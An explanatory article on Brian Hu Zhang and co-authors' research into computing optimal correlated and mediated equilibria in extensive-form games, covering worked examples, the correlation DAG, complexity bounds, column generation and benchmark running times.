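# Brian Hu Zhang on computing optimal correlated and mediated equilibria in extensive-form games

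## What can a mediator's recommendations achieve, and why is the best plan hard to find?

In game theory, a mediator is a trusted third party that recommends an action to each player but cannot enforce it. A plan of recommendations is a correlated equilibrium if each player does best by following their recommendations as long as the others follow theirs. Robert Aumann introduced the idea in 1974 as a generalisation of the Nash equilibrium, in which players choose independently and nobody gains by changing strategy alone. A game usually has many correlated equilibria, some far better than others. An optimal equilibrium maximises a chosen linear objective, most often social welfare, which is the sum of the players' expected payoffs.

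Brian Hu Zhang worked on computing optimal equilibria as a doctoral student of Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University and is now a postdoctoral researcher at MIT. *Optimal Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (2025), by Zhang, Gabriele Farina, Andrea Celli and Sandholm, deals with mediators that only send recommendations. A shorter version appeared at a conference in 2022. That year, Zhang and Sandholm published *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games*, on mediators that also receive messages and remember them.

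### Chicken

The game of Chicken shows what recommendations can add. Two drivers head toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The first number in each cell is the row driver's payoff.

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Row goes straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Without a mediator, the game has two lopsided Nash equilibria, in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and one symmetric equilibrium, in which both randomise. In the symmetric one, each driver must swerve with a probability $p$ that leaves the other indifferent. Swerving yields $6p + 2(1-p)$ on average and going straight yields $7p$, so $p = 2/3$. Each driver's expected payoff is then 14/3, about 4.67, and they crash one time in nine.

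A mediator can pick one of the three non-crash outcomes, each with probability 1/3, and privately tell each driver what to do. A driver told to go straight knows that the other was told to swerve, so obeying gives 7 instead of 6. A driver told to swerve thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so obeying gives an average of 4 instead of 3.5. Both drivers therefore obey, and each has an expected payoff of 5.

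It would be nicer still to recommend (6,6) every time. But then a driver who hears "swerve" knows that the other will swerve too, and goes straight for 7. To see how often the mediator can get away with (6,6), let $x$ be its probability and $y$ the probability of each lopsided outcome. In the cases where a driver hears "swerve", obeying contributes $6x + 2y$ to that driver's expected payoff and going straight contributes $7x$. Obedience therefore requires

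$$6x + 2y \ge 7x, \quad\text{that is,}\quad x \le 2y.$$

Since $x + 2y = 1$ when the mediator never recommends a crash, $x$ can be at most 1/2. Recommending crashes would lower welfare without allowing a larger $x$. The best plan puts probability 1/2 on (6,6) and 1/4 on each lopsided outcome, which gives each driver an expected payoff of 5.25. A driver who hears "swerve" is then indifferent between obeying and going straight.

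Secrecy matters because if the mediator announced both recommendations, the drivers would follow them only when the pair was a Nash equilibrium, and no lottery over Nash equilibria gives the two drivers more than 14/3 each on average. Because the plan includes lopsided outcomes, a driver told to swerve knows the other may be going straight, which makes the recommendation worth following.

A small linear program finds the best plan for Chicken, since the objective and the obedience constraints are linear in four probabilities. The same approach works for any game written out as a table. Celli, Coniglio and Gatti (2019) note in *Computing Optimal Ex Ante Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Sequential Games* that, with a fixed number of players, linear programming takes time polynomial in the size of the table. The problem gets harder when players move more than once and learn things along the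 way.

### When a player may refuse

An extensive-form game is a tree of successive moves. Each internal node belongs to a player or to chance, which moves with fixed, known probabilities, and each leaf has a payoff for every player. Private information is represented by information sets, which are groups of nodes that the player to move cannot tell apart. For example, a poker player who has not seen the opponent's cards faces one information set containing a node for each hand the opponent might hold. Players have perfect recall, meaning they never forget what they knew or did. A player's complete plan specifies one action at each of their information sets.

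The mediator publicly announces a correlated profile, which is a probability distribution over complete plans for all the players. It then privately draws one combination of plans. Whenever a player reaches an information set, the mediator recommends the action that the drawn plan prescribes there. A player who refuses gets no further recommendations, which helps the mediator because it discourages early refusal.

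In a one-shot game like Chicken there is only one moment at which to refuse. In a tree there are many, and the choice of moment gives three kinds of equilibrium. Picture a ride-sharing company that can direct its drivers but cannot compel them:

- In a normal-form coarse correlated equilibrium (NFCCE), a driver decides at the start of the shift whether to work under the company's dispatch. Drivers who sign on must follow every instruction until the shift ends.
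- In an extensive-form coarse correlated equilibrium (EFCCE), a driver can quit at any decision point, but only before seeing the next instruction. Whoever asks for the instruction must carry it out.
- In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE), a driver sees each instruction first and can then ignore it.

"Coarse" means that a player commits before seeing the recommendation. Von Stengel and Forges (2008), in *Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium*, introduced the EFCE, and Farina, Bianchi and Sandholm (2019), in *Coarse Correlation in Extensive-Form Games*, added the EFCCE as an intermediate case. Zhang and colleagues describe the differences using triggers, the points at which a player can stop following the mediator. For an NFCCE, each player has one trigger, the start of the game. For an EFCCE, every information set is a trigger, and for an EFCE, every pairing of an information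 set with a recommendation is a trigger. A correlated profile is an equilibrium of a given kind if no player can profit by switching to another strategy at any trigger allowed for that kind.

Their test games include a ride-sharing game of this sort, in which two drivers move around a road network and earn points by serving requests.

### A game that separates the three

A small signalling game in the journal paper shows that the timing matters. Chance picks left or right with equal probability. A sender sees the choice and signals left or right. A receiver sees the signal but not chance's move, and guesses left or right. The sender earns a point if the guess matches chance's move. The receiver's payoff is always zero, so the receiver is willing to follow any recommendation from the mediator.

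If chance went left and the sender also signalled left, the sender moves again, betting on the receiver's guess without having seen it. A correct bet earns a bonus point. Zhang (2024), in *New Solution Concepts, Algorithms, and Applications for Extensive-Form Games*, lists the payoff at each leaf. The sender's payoffs are as follows.

| Chance | Signal | Guess | Sender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
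| Left | Left | Left | 2 after betting left, 1 after betting right |
| Left | Left | Right | 0 after betting left, 1 after betting right |
| Left | Right | Left | 1 |
| Left | Right | Right | 0 |
| Right | Either | Left | 0 |
| Right | Either | Right | 1 |

Suppose first that the mediator flips a hidden fair coin. On heads, it tells the sender to signal truthfully, the receiver to copy the signal, and the sender to bet right. On tails, it tells the sender to signal the opposite of the truth and the receiver to guess the opposite of the signal. The guess always matches chance's move and the sender never wins the bonus, so the sender's payoff is 1.

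This plan is an NFCCE. A sender who refuses recommendations at the start does not know the coin's result, so the receiver is equally likely to read any signal either way. If chance goes left, the sender's best reply is to signal left, which yields 1 on average with either bet. If chance goes right, every signal yields 1/2. Refusing is therefore worth 3/4 on average, less than the 1 from following the plan.

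It is not an EFCCE, because the sender can obey until the bet and then stop. The mediator never leads the sender to the bet on tails, so a sender who arrives there knows that the coin came up heads and that the receiver has guessed left. Betting left then gives the sender a payoff of 2, while obeying gives 1. This happens in a quarter of plays, so the sender's expected payoff rises from 1 to 5/4. The sender could not deviate this way from the start of the game, because they have to follow the signalling recommendation to learn how the coin landed.

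In another plan, if the coin lands heads, the sender signals truthfully, the receiver copies the signal, and the sender bets left. If it lands tails, the sender always signals "right" and the receiver always guesses "right". If chance went left, the sender gets 2 on heads and 0 on tails. If chance went right, the sender gets 1 either way. The sender's average is again 1.

This time the sender never gains by quitting before seeing the recommendation. At the bet, and after chance goes right, obeying already gives the sender the highest payoff possible there. After chance goes left, obeying is worth 1, the average of 2 and 0. Quitting and signalling left also gives an expected 1, because the receiver is equally likely to guess either way, and quitting and signalling right gives 0. So the plan is an EFCCE.

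It is not an EFCE. If chance went left and the mediator recommends "right", the sender can infer tails and so knows that the receiver will guess "right" regardless of the signal. Obeying gives the sender 0, while signalling "left" and then betting "right" gives 1. This deviation again raises the sender's expected payoff from 1 to 5/4, but this time the gain depends on seeing the recommendation before deciding.

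Finally, the mediator can drop the coin and always use the heads half of the second plan. The sender then gets 2 or 1 depending on chance, for an average of 3/2, the highest average possible in this game. No player wants to deviate at any point, so this plan is an EFCE and also a Nash equilibrium.

### What fewer chances to refuse are worth

Farina and colleagues proved that, in general, every EFCE is an EFCCE and every EFCCE is an NFCCE. A player who refuses before seeing a recommendation treats all possible recommendations alike, so the gain is an average of the gains from refusing after each one. If none of those is positive, the average isn't either. Similarly, refusing at the start amounts to refusing blind at whichever information set the player reaches first. The best NFCCE is therefore at least as good as the best EFCCE, which is at least as good as the best EFCE, whatever the mediator's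 objective.

Allowing more equilibria can leave the optimal value unchanged. In the signalling game, an EFCE already achieves the best possible welfare, 3/2, so the extra equilibria help only a mediator with a different objective. There is no gain in Chicken either, because a driver who must commit in advance compares obeying with always going straight, and that comparison reduces to the same inequality, $x \le 2y$.

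The gap can also be arbitrarily large. Celli and colleagues give a game with a parameter $k > 1$ in which two players each move once, without seeing the other's move. Both can choose A or B, and the second player can also choose C. The first player gets $k$ if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and $-k^2$ otherwise. The second player gets 0 from A or B, and from C gets 1 against A and −1 against B.

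The mediator could flip a fair coin to choose between both-A and both-B. A second player who must commit before seeing the recommendation has no reason to refuse, since C's expected payoff is zero. Expected welfare is then $(k+1)/2$. But a second player who sees the recommendation "A" before committing knows that the first player will play A, and switches to C. The best plan that this player will follow is both-B every time, with welfare 1. At $k = 99$, welfare is 50 if the second player must commit first and 1 otherwise. Celli and colleagues make this comparison for plans revealed before play begins, but because each player moves only once, the gap between the best EFCCE and the best EFCE is the same.

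This improvement depends on the coarse notions' assumption that a player who accepts is bound to obey. Zhang describes the mediator in an NFCCE as in effect taking over and playing on behalf of everyone who has not deviated. A ride-sharing company can use an NFCCE only if something such as a contract holds drivers to a choice they made at the start of the shift. If drivers can turn down any job after seeing it, the EFCE is the right notion, and the company can count only on its lower welfare.

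### One equilibrium or the best one

We could reuse the linear program from Chicken by writing the tree out as a table, but this is impractical in general. A player with 30 information sets and two actions at each has over a billion complete plans, although the tree itself may be small. The running times below are therefore stated in terms of the size of the game tree. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of that size.

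By this measure, finding some equilibrium is easy. Huang and von Stengel (2008), in *Computing an Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium in Polynomial Time*, gave an algorithm that finds one EFCE, which by the nesting above is also an EFCCE and an NFCCE. The algorithm adapts a method called Ellipsoid Against Hope, which searches for a proof that no equilibrium exists. Because one always does, every attempted proof fails, and the profiles that refute these attempts can be mixed into an equilibrium. Players can also approximate an EFCE without a central computation. Zhang and colleagues cite learning procedures whose average play over $T$ rounds comes within about $1/\sqrt{T}$ of an EFCE with high probability. Neither approach offers control over which equilibrium is found.

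The best equilibrium can be harder to find. In two-player games without chance moves, von Stengel and Forges showed that a polynomial number of linear constraints describes the set of EFCEs, so a linear program of manageable size can find the best one. They also proved that the problem becomes NP-hard once the game has either chance moves or a third player. This means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also yield one for every problem in the large class NP, which most computer scientists think is impossible. The problem is NP-hard for all three kinds of equilibrium.

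A game built from a logic puzzle makes it fairly clear why the best plan is hard to find. The puzzle is a formula made of clauses, such as "x or y" and "not-x or y". Chance picks a clause at random. The first player sees the clause and names one of its variables. The second player sees the variable but not the clause, and declares it true or false. Both players score 1 if that value makes the clause true, and 0 otherwise.

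The tree is small, with six leaves per clause when each clause has three variables. But a complete plan for the second player must assign true or false to every variable in the formula. The players can guarantee a score of 1 exactly when some assignment makes every clause true. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-hard problem. Randomising over plans cannot help, because the average score never exceeds the score of the best plan. Because the players share a payoff, a plan that maximises it is an equilibrium of all three kinds.

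The same game shows that an equilibrium can be worse than the best one. With the two clauses above, suppose the first player always names x, and the second declares x true but would declare y false. They score half the time. If the first player switches to y, the second calls it false and the score does not improve. If the second player changes the answer for y, the score stays the same because the first player never names y. So this is an equilibrium, and an algorithm guaranteed only to find an equilibrium may return it. Yet if the first player named y and the second declared it true, they would score every time.

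The problem is hard because the mediator must choose one recommendation for each variable regardless of the clause in play, since the second player cannot see the clause and the recommendation must not reveal it. Both players want the same thing, so incentives don't add to the difficulty. A mediator that could hear the clause from the first player and remember it when advising the second would avoid this difficulty. For a mediator that cannot, no efficient algorithm can solve the worst case unless P = NP. Many games are much easier than the worst case, and how much easier depends largely on how much the players know that is not common knowledge.

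## When can the best correlated equilibrium be computed exactly?

Zhang and colleagues find the best equilibrium by turning the mediator into a player. Their mediator-augmented game contains the original players, a mediator who makes recommendations, and explicit moves at which each original player obeys or deviates. They then look for the mediator's best strategy among those whose recommendations the other players are willing to obey.

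### The mediator as a player

The moves in the augmented game depend on when a player may refuse. For an NFCCE, the game opens with a round in which each player in turn obeys or deviates, and at most one may deviate. For an EFCCE, a player makes that choice before each of their moves. In both cases, the mediator moves for players who obey, while a deviator makes their own moves from then on. For an EFCE, the mediator makes a recommendation as a move, and the player responds with an action.

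The augmented game has to represent at most one deviator, because an equilibrium only requires that no single player can gain by deviating while the others obey. Each node records the position in the original tree, any current recommendation, and the trigger at which a player deviated, if one has. At the end, the players get their original payoffs and the mediator gets the value of the objective, such as social welfare. The augmented game is only polynomially larger than the original.

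This construction is new in the journal version. In the conference version, Zhang and colleagues attached triggers directly to positions in the original tree.

The mediator has one information set for each information set of the original game. A deterministic mediator strategy therefore specifies one complete plan for each player, and a randomised one is a correlated profile. The profile is an equilibrium exactly when obeying the mediator is a best response for every player.

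### Turning obedience into linear constraints

Let the vector $\xi$ describe the mediator's strategy. For each final position in the augmented game, it gives the probability that the mediator makes all of its own moves on the way there. The problem is then

$$\max_{\xi}\; g^\top \xi \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{x_i}\; \xi^\top A_i x_i \;\le\; b_i^\top \xi \quad\text{for every player } i.$$

The vector $g$ holds the objective, $x_i$ is a strategy for player $i$, $A_i$ holds that player's payoffs when the others obey, and $b_i^\top\xi$ is the player's payoff from obeying. The problem is not yet a linear program, because each constraint contains a maximisation and multiplies two unknowns.

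For a fixed $\xi$, though, the inner maximisation is itself a linear program. Player $i$ has perfect recall, so a short list of linear constraints, $F_i x_i = f_i$ and $x_i \ge 0$, describes all their strategies. Every linear program of this sort has a dual, which is a minimisation problem with the same optimal value. Replacing the inner maximisation by its dual gives

$$A_i^\top \xi \le F_i^\top v_i, \qquad f_i^\top v_i \le b_i^\top \xi.$$

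Any $v_i$ that satisfies the first condition gives an upper bound on what player $i$ can get by deviating. The second condition requires this bound to be at most the payoff from obeying. Both conditions are linear in $\xi$ and $v_i$.

The signalling game shows what the new variables mean. Suppose the sender is thinking of refusing at the start, as an NFCCE allows. Let $q$ be the probability that the receiver guesses left after the signal "left", and $r$ the probability of the same guess after "right". The sender's dual variables put limits on the value of reaching the bet, of chance going left and of chance going right, each weighted by chance's probability of 1/2:

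$$v_{\text{bet}} \ge q,\quad v_{\text{bet}} \ge \tfrac12,\quad v_{\text{left}} \ge v_{\text{bet}},\quad v_{\text{left}} \ge \tfrac r2,\quad v_{\text{right}} \ge \tfrac{1-q}{2},\quad v_{\text{right}} \ge \tfrac{1-r}{2}.$$

There is one inequality for each action a deviator could take. For example, betting left pays 2 with probability $q$ in the half of plays where chance goes left, which contributes $q$. The final constraint requires $v_{\text{left}} + v_{\text{right}}$ to be at most the sender's payoff from obeying. In the hidden-coin plan that was an NFCCE, $q = r = 1/2$. The smallest allowed values are then $v_{\text{left}} = 1/2$ and $v_{\text{right}} = 1/4$, which add up to 3/4, the value of refusing.

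### What the mediator has to forget

The program still needs constraints that restrict $\xi$ to vectors that correspond to actual strategies. For a player with perfect recall, one equation per information set is enough. But the mediator advises several players and must not leak one player's private information to another, so it has to act with imperfect recall, as if it forgot what it knew about one player when advising another.

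A small example shows why simple equations no longer suffice. Two players each see a private random bit and then answer 0 or 1. The mediator wants their answers to differ if both bits are 1 and to match otherwise. For each pair of bits, a table of probabilities can give each of the two acceptable pairs of answers probability 1/2. Each player then answers 0 half the time, whatever the other player's bit is, so the table passes every check for leaked information.

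Yet no mediator can produce it. A plan fixes each player's answer to each bit. If the answers match for the three pairs of bits where they should, all four answers are equal, so they also match when both bits are 1, where they should differ. Every plan fails for at least one of the four pairs, so every mixture of plans fails at least a quarter of the time. Extra constraints can rule out such tables, but Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed that the number needed can be exponential unless P = NP.

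### The correlation DAG

We can avoid this by replacing the forgetful mediator with one who only learns things it will never have to forget. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain the idea in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* with a team of colluding poker players, whose coordinator sees the bets but not the cards. Because the coordinator doesn't know a player's actual hand, it gives an instruction for every hand the player might hold. When the player acts, the coordinator rules out the hands that had a different instruction.

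In the general construction, two positions at the same depth are connected if some information set of the mediator contains both of them or continuations of both, since the mediator must then be unable to tell them apart. A belief is a connected set of positions that are still possible under the mediator's strategy so far. At each belief, the mediator chooses a prescription, which is one action for every information set that overlaps the belief. This leaves a new set of possible positions. If that set splits into unconnected pieces, the mediator learns which piece the game is in, and that piece is the next belief.

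Different sequences of prescriptions can lead to the same belief, and what can happen next depends only on that belief. The construction therefore merges all situations with the same belief into one node, which turns a tree into a directed acyclic graph (DAG), where branches can rejoin but never loop back. Zhang and colleagues call it the correlation DAG.

A strategy is then a flow through the graph. One unit of probability enters at the top. At each decision node, the total flowing in must equal the total flowing out across the prescriptions. Where the next belief depends on chance or on a deviating player, the full amount passes to every possible next belief, because $\xi$ includes only the mediator's share of the probability. These constraints are all linear equations, so an ordinary solver can find the best equilibrium once the graph has been built, though there may be very many extra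 variables.

The method requires a timeable game, meaning that all positions in an information set lie at the same depth of the tree. Adding dummy moves can put many other games into this form.

### How large the graph gets

The size of the graph depends mainly on how much players know that is not common knowledge. A public state is a set of positions such that it is always common knowledge whether the game has reached one of them. Each position in a public state determines the latest information set each player has reached. The information complexity $k$ is the largest number of distinct information sets of this kind in any one public state, counted across all its positions and all players.

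In the signalling game, chance may have gone either way in the public state after the signal "left", so the sender's latest information set is either "chance went left" or "chance went right". The receiver's is "the signal was left" in both cases. That makes three information sets, and no other public state has more, so $k = 3$.

Zhang and colleagues prove the following bounds, where $b$ is the largest number of actions at any player's move and $d$ is the depth of the tree. $O^*$ omits factors polynomial in the size of the game. The signalling game has $b = 2$ and $d = 4$, and the last column shows the effect of raising only $k$.

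| Equilibrium | Bound | $b=2$, $d=4$, $k=3$ | $b=2$, $d=4$, $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFCCE | $O^*((b+1)^k)$ | 27 | 59,049 |
| EFCCE | $O^*((b+d-1)^k)$ | 125 | 9,765,625 |
| EFCE | $O^*((bd)^k)$ | 512 | 1,073,741,824 |

Each base is the number of possibilities for one of the $k$ information sets. For an NFCCE, either the mediator's plan does not lead the player there, or it does and prescribes one of $b$ actions, which gives $b+1$ possibilities.

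For an EFCCE, it also matters where the plan departed from the path to that information set. A player who refuses partway through could still reach it, but only from a point on the plan's path. The plan could have departed at up to $d-1$ earlier information sets, so there are $b+d-1$ possibilities. For an EFCE, the player has also seen the recommendation at the information set where the plan departed, which could be any of $b$ actions, so the total is $b(d-1)+b = bd$. The conference version gives $b+d-2$ for the EFCCE, but the bound is the same because that version counts a tree with only a root as having depth 1 instead of 0.

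For any fixed $k$, all three bounds are polynomial in the size of the game. If chance privately gives each of $n$ players one of $T$ types and everything afterwards is public, then $k = nT$, however long the game lasts. According to Zhang and colleagues, no polynomial-time algorithm was known for this setting even with two players and two types. But $k$ can be large in familiar games. In two-player Texas hold'em, each player can hold any of 1,326 two-card hands, so $k$ can reach 2,652.

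### When moves are public

The bounds improve further if everyone sees the players' actions, as in poker. A choice among many actions can then be split into a series of two-way choices without increasing $k$. This removes $b$ from two of the bounds, leaving $O^*(3^k)$ for the NFCCE and $O^*(d^k)$ for the EFCCE. Splitting doesn't work for the EFCE, where each recommended action is a separate trigger, because it changes what a player knows when deciding whether to deviate.

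The journal version shows that the graph has polynomial size for all three kinds of equilibrium when there are two players and every chance move is public. This theorem, which is not in the conference version, doesn't follow from the bounds above, since $k$ can grow in proportion to the size of the game even when there are no chance moves.

The proof shows that each belief involves a recommendation at only one information set. Suppose a belief contained two information sets of player 1 where the mediator had to give advice. The paths to them could not have split at a chance move, because chance moves are public, or at a move of player 1, because the plan recommends only one action there. So they split at a move of player 2. But for the two sets to be connected in one belief, the plan would have to recommend both of player 2's actions at that move, which is impossible. Each belief therefore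 corresponds to a different pairing of one player's information set with a sequence of the other player's moves, and there are only polynomially many such pairings.

Gabriele Farina and Tuomas Sandholm had already published a polynomial-time algorithm for this case at NeurIPS in 2020. Their result covers a wider class, which they call triangle-free games. Roughly, a triangle consists of two information sets for each player where, in at least three of the four cross-pairings, both sets can be reached in the same play. The game with private bits has a triangle because this holds for all four pairings. In triangle-free games, the simple consistency checks that failed in that game are enough to describe the mediator's strategies exactly.

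The two methods produce essentially the same representation when chance moves are public and the game is timeable. In other games they can differ, because Farina and Sandholm's algorithm chooses the order in which to consider information sets as it runs, while the correlation DAG follows the order of the tree. As a result, the DAG can be exponentially large in some triangle-free games that their algorithm solves in polynomial time. But the DAG works for any timeable game, with any number of players, and comes with a bound on its size. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether one algorithm could combine these advantages.

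### Can the depth be removed?

The EFCCE and EFCE bounds have the depth in the base, so they get worse as the game gets longer, even if $k$ stays the same. Zhang and colleagues argue that no better representation can avoid this. Their proof uses the k-CLIQUE problem, which asks whether a graph contains $m$ vertices that are all joined to one another. Under the widely held conjecture FPT ≠ W[1], no algorithm solves this problem in time $f(m)$ times a polynomial in the size of the graph, for any function $f$.

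Given a graph with $n$ vertices, they build a two-player game. Chance picks a slot from 1 to $m$ and shows it to player 1, who then has $n+1$ successive opportunities to exit and end the game. If player 1 never exits, chance picks a slot for player 2, who has $n$ opportunities to exit. If a player plans to exit at the fifth opportunity after seeing slot 3, the plan in effect puts vertex 5 in slot 3. A plan for both players is therefore a pair of lists, each with at most one vertex per slot.

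The mediator scores when the players see the same slot and name the same vertex, or see different slots and name vertices joined by an edge. The mediator can get the maximum score only if the two lists are identical and every two vertices on them are joined, which means the graph has a clique of size $m$.

Player 2 moves only if player 1 has not exited, so the two exits can occur together only if player 1 ignores a recommendation to exit. The EFCE representation has to include the probability of this combination because evaluating that deviation requires it. In the EFCCE representation, player 1 deviates before seeing the recommendation, so each entry gives the probability that the plan had kept player 1 in the game up to that point. The difference between neighbouring entries gives the probability of an exit at a particular opportunity, which is why player 1 has one extra entry.

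For an NFCCE, player 1 can deviate only at the start, before getting any recommendation, so no entry links player 1's recommended exit to player 2's, and the reduction fails. This is consistent with the bounds, because the game has $b = 2$ and $k$ at most $2m$, while its depth grows with $n$. The NFCCE bound is at most $9^m$ times a polynomial, whereas the other two bounds contain powers of $n$ whose exponents grow with $m$.

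Zhang and colleagues point out a limitation of this result. The proof uses an objective that rewards the mediator for what happens after a deviation, whereas social welfare and other ordinary objectives depend only on where the game ends, regardless of whether anyone deviated. So the theorem shows that it is hard to optimise over the mediator's strategy set for an EFCCE or EFCE, but not strictly that it is hard to find the best equilibrium. They know of no method for finding the best equilibrium that could not also optimise over that strategy set, so the theorem limits all known methods. A new method that exploited the simpler form of ordinary objectives might still avoid this limit.

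### What later work adds

Carminati and colleagues give stronger evidence that running time must grow exponentially with $k$. They assume the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that solving satisfiability problems with three variables per clause takes time exponential in the number of variables. Under this assumption, they show that no algorithm can find the best strategy for a player with imperfect recall in time $2^{o(k)}$ times a polynomial, where the exponent $o(k)$ grows more slowly than $k$. The result applies to all three kinds of equilibrium, because a mediator advising players with identical payoffs faces the same problem. It concerns the best strategy itself, so it also avoids the limitation of the clique proof.

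Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, settle the worst-case complexity of deciding whether a game has an equilibrium whose value exceeds a given threshold. Earlier work had shown that this problem is NP-hard for all three kinds of equilibrium. They show that it is also in NP, even when the number of players is not fixed, so whenever such an equilibrium exists, there is a short proof of it that can be checked in polynomial time.

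The proof is a list of plans for the mediator to mix. Only polynomially many probabilities affect the players' payoffs and their incentives to deviate. By Carathéodory's theorem, any point in the convex hull of a set in $D$ dimensions is a mixture of at most $D+1$ points from that set. Any equilibrium can therefore be replaced by one that has the same value and mixes only polynomially many combinations of plans, even though there may be exponentially many to choose from. Given the right list, the probabilities can be found with a small linear program.

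## What can be done when the exact representation is too large?

The correlation DAG can be too large for a computer's memory, even in a small game, if the players have enough private information. For such games, Zhang and colleagues use column generation, which solves a large linear program by starting with a few candidate strategies and adding others only when they improve the answer. Their two-player version keeps the obedience constraints but searches only mixtures of the strategies found so far.

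### One player fixed, the other free

The building blocks are semi-randomised plans, in which one player follows a fixed complete plan and the other randomises independently. Every correlated profile is a mixture of these, because it is a mixture of pairs of complete plans, and each pair is a semi-randomised plan in which the second player does not randomise. But one semi-randomised plan can replace a great many pairs, so a good mixture may need only a few semi-randomised plans.

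Semi-randomised plans are also easy to encode for a solver, which can search them using linear constraints and some yes-or-no variables for one player's choices. The simple consistency checks are enough in general when that player's choices must all have probability 0 or 1. This requirement rules out the impossible table in the game with private bits, which passed every simple check but had each player give each answer half the time.

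### The loop

Each round begins by solving the master program, which finds the best equilibrium among mixtures of the stored strategies. The solver also returns dual values, which amount to a deviation $x_i$ and a multiplier $\gamma_i$ for each player $i$. The multiplier $\gamma_i$ is the rate at which the objective would rise if the mediator could let player $i$ gain slightly from deviating.

The next step, called the pricing problem, uses these prices to look for a new plan. It finds the semi-randomised plan $\xi$ that maximises

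$$g^\top \xi \;-\; \sum_i \gamma_i\,\bigl(\xi^\top A_i x_i - b_i^\top \xi\bigr).$$

The first term is the objective, and the bracket is player $i$'s gain from the deviation. A plan therefore scores well if it serves the objective without making disobedience too attractive. The yes-or-no variables make this a mixed-integer program, which is harder to solve than a linear program, but commercial solvers can often handle it.

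If the best plan scores higher than the master program's current value, the loop stores both players' strategies from that plan and starts another round. Otherwise, the current equilibrium is optimal.

The first few strategies may not allow any equilibrium. If so, the loop first minimizes the largest gain from deviating, adding strategies until that gain is zero. This is always possible because every game has an equilibrium. Each later round produces an equilibrium, so a run that then hits its time limit can still return one.

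In Chicken, suppose the only stored strategy for each driver is a fair coin flip between swerving and going straight. The master program can put probability 1/2 on the row driver flipping while the column driver swerves, and 1/2 on the reverse. This puts probability 1/2 on (6,6) and 1/4 on each lopsided outcome, which is the best plan found earlier, with total welfare 10.5.

The loop must still prove that this is optimal. Several prices are consistent with the first master program. Suppose the solver returns zero. The pricing problem then ignores deviations, and its solution is (6,6), which scores 12, so the loop stores "swerve" for both drivers. In the second round, welfare stays at 10.5, but the only consistent price is 3/4 for each driver.

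A driver who hears "swerve" and goes straight gains 1 if the other driver swerves and loses 2 if the other goes straight. With a multiplier of 3/4 on these gains and losses, (6,6) scores $12 - 2 \times \tfrac34 = 10.5$. Each outcome where only one driver swerves scores $9 + 2 \times \tfrac34 = 10.5$, and a crash scores 0. No outcome scores more than 10.5, so the loop stops.

### What the second side adds

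Farina, Celli, Nicola Gatti and Sandholm had published a one-sided version in 2021 for teams of colluding players. It stores fixed strategies for a player selected in advance, and only the other player can randomise freely. The two-sided version stores a strategy for each player, and the master program determines which one to hold fixed. The master program can also split the probability between the two options and reselect the other player's strategy each time.

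This gives the master program more plans to choose from. Suppose the one-sided method has stored only "swerve" for the row driver. The column driver will not obey a recommendation to swerve, so the best plan is a lopsided outcome with total welfare 9. The method must also store "go straight" to reach 10.5. If the two-sided method has stored "swerve" for each driver, it can already mix all three non-crash outcomes and reach 10.5.

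Both versions can be slow in the worst case. In the game built from a logic puzzle, the players share a payoff, so with prices of zero the pricing problem amounts to solving the puzzle, which is NP-hard. The loop may also take a very large number of rounds, because a player can have exponentially many complete plans and there is no guarantee that the loop will need only a few of them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical guarantees are poor and justify the method by its performance in practice.

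To save time, their implementation first solves the pricing problem without the yes-or-no requirement. It solves the slower version, with the requirement, only if the first answer isn't a semi-randomised plan. It also stores good plans that the solver found on the way to the best one, since finding them takes no extra computation.

### Running times

Zhang and colleagues gave each run 4 processor threads, 64 GB of memory and 6 hours. They compared their two methods with one-sided generation and with a linear program that uses only the simple consistency checks, which is correct only in triangle-free games. These times are from the full text of the conference version:

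| Game | Leaves | $k$ | Equilibrium | Simple checks | One-sided | Two-sided | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship (2B323) | 191,916 | 12 | NFCCE | 1m 5s | over 6h | over 6h | 2.8s |
| Battleship (2B323) | 191,916 | 12 | EFCE | out of memory | over 6h | out of memory | 1m 55s |
| Sheriff (2S133) | 5,632 | 12 | EFCE | 6.5s | over 6h | over 6h | 2.5s |
| Ride-sharing (2RS22) | 484 | 15 | NFCCE | not valid | 0.08s | 0.28s | 0.20s |
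| Ride-sharing (2RS23) | 4,096 | 44 | NFCCE | not valid | 2.6s | 3.1s | out of memory |
| Ride-sharing (2RS23) | 4,096 | 44 | EFCE | not valid | over 6h | 6m 35s | out of memory |

In this Battleship game, the players each hide one ship on a 3-by-2 grid and exchange shots for three rounds. In Sheriff, a smuggler bargains with a sheriff over a bribe. The two ride-sharing games use the same road map, but each driver can take two steps in one game and three in the other.

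The size of the tree is a poor predictor of difficulty. The Battleship game has 47 times as many leaves as the larger ride-sharing game, yet it can be solved with the DAG in under two minutes, while the DAG for the ride-sharing game does not fit in memory. The ride-sharing drivers start at random places and see each other only when they are on the same or neighbouring nodes, so they have a great deal of private information, and $k$ reaches 44. Since $k$ is easy to compute, a user can check it before choosing a method.

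The DAG's advantage over the simple consistency checks is much smaller than its advantage over column generation. In Sheriff, both kinds of column generation ran out of time, while the checks took 6.5 seconds and the DAG was about 2.6 times as fast as the checks. More importantly, the DAG solved the Battleship game for an EFCE when the checks ran out of memory.

The older one-sided method was faster by a fraction of a second in two cases, both NFCCEs in the ride-sharing games. For an EFCE in the larger game, the two-sided method finished in under seven minutes, while the one-sided method ran for more than six hours.

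Zhang and colleagues tested only the DAG on three-player games. They say these tests were the first to compute optimal equilibria in large games with more than two players. Solving three-player Leduc, a simplified poker game with 8,762 leaves, took between 2 and 51 seconds, depending on the kind of equilibrium. Column generation could in principle handle more players, but they expect it to help less because only one player could randomise in each building block.

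The journal version mentions a later method, also by Zhang and co-authors, that combines a DAG with column generation and has the strengths of both.

### Three cards from the end of a bridge hand

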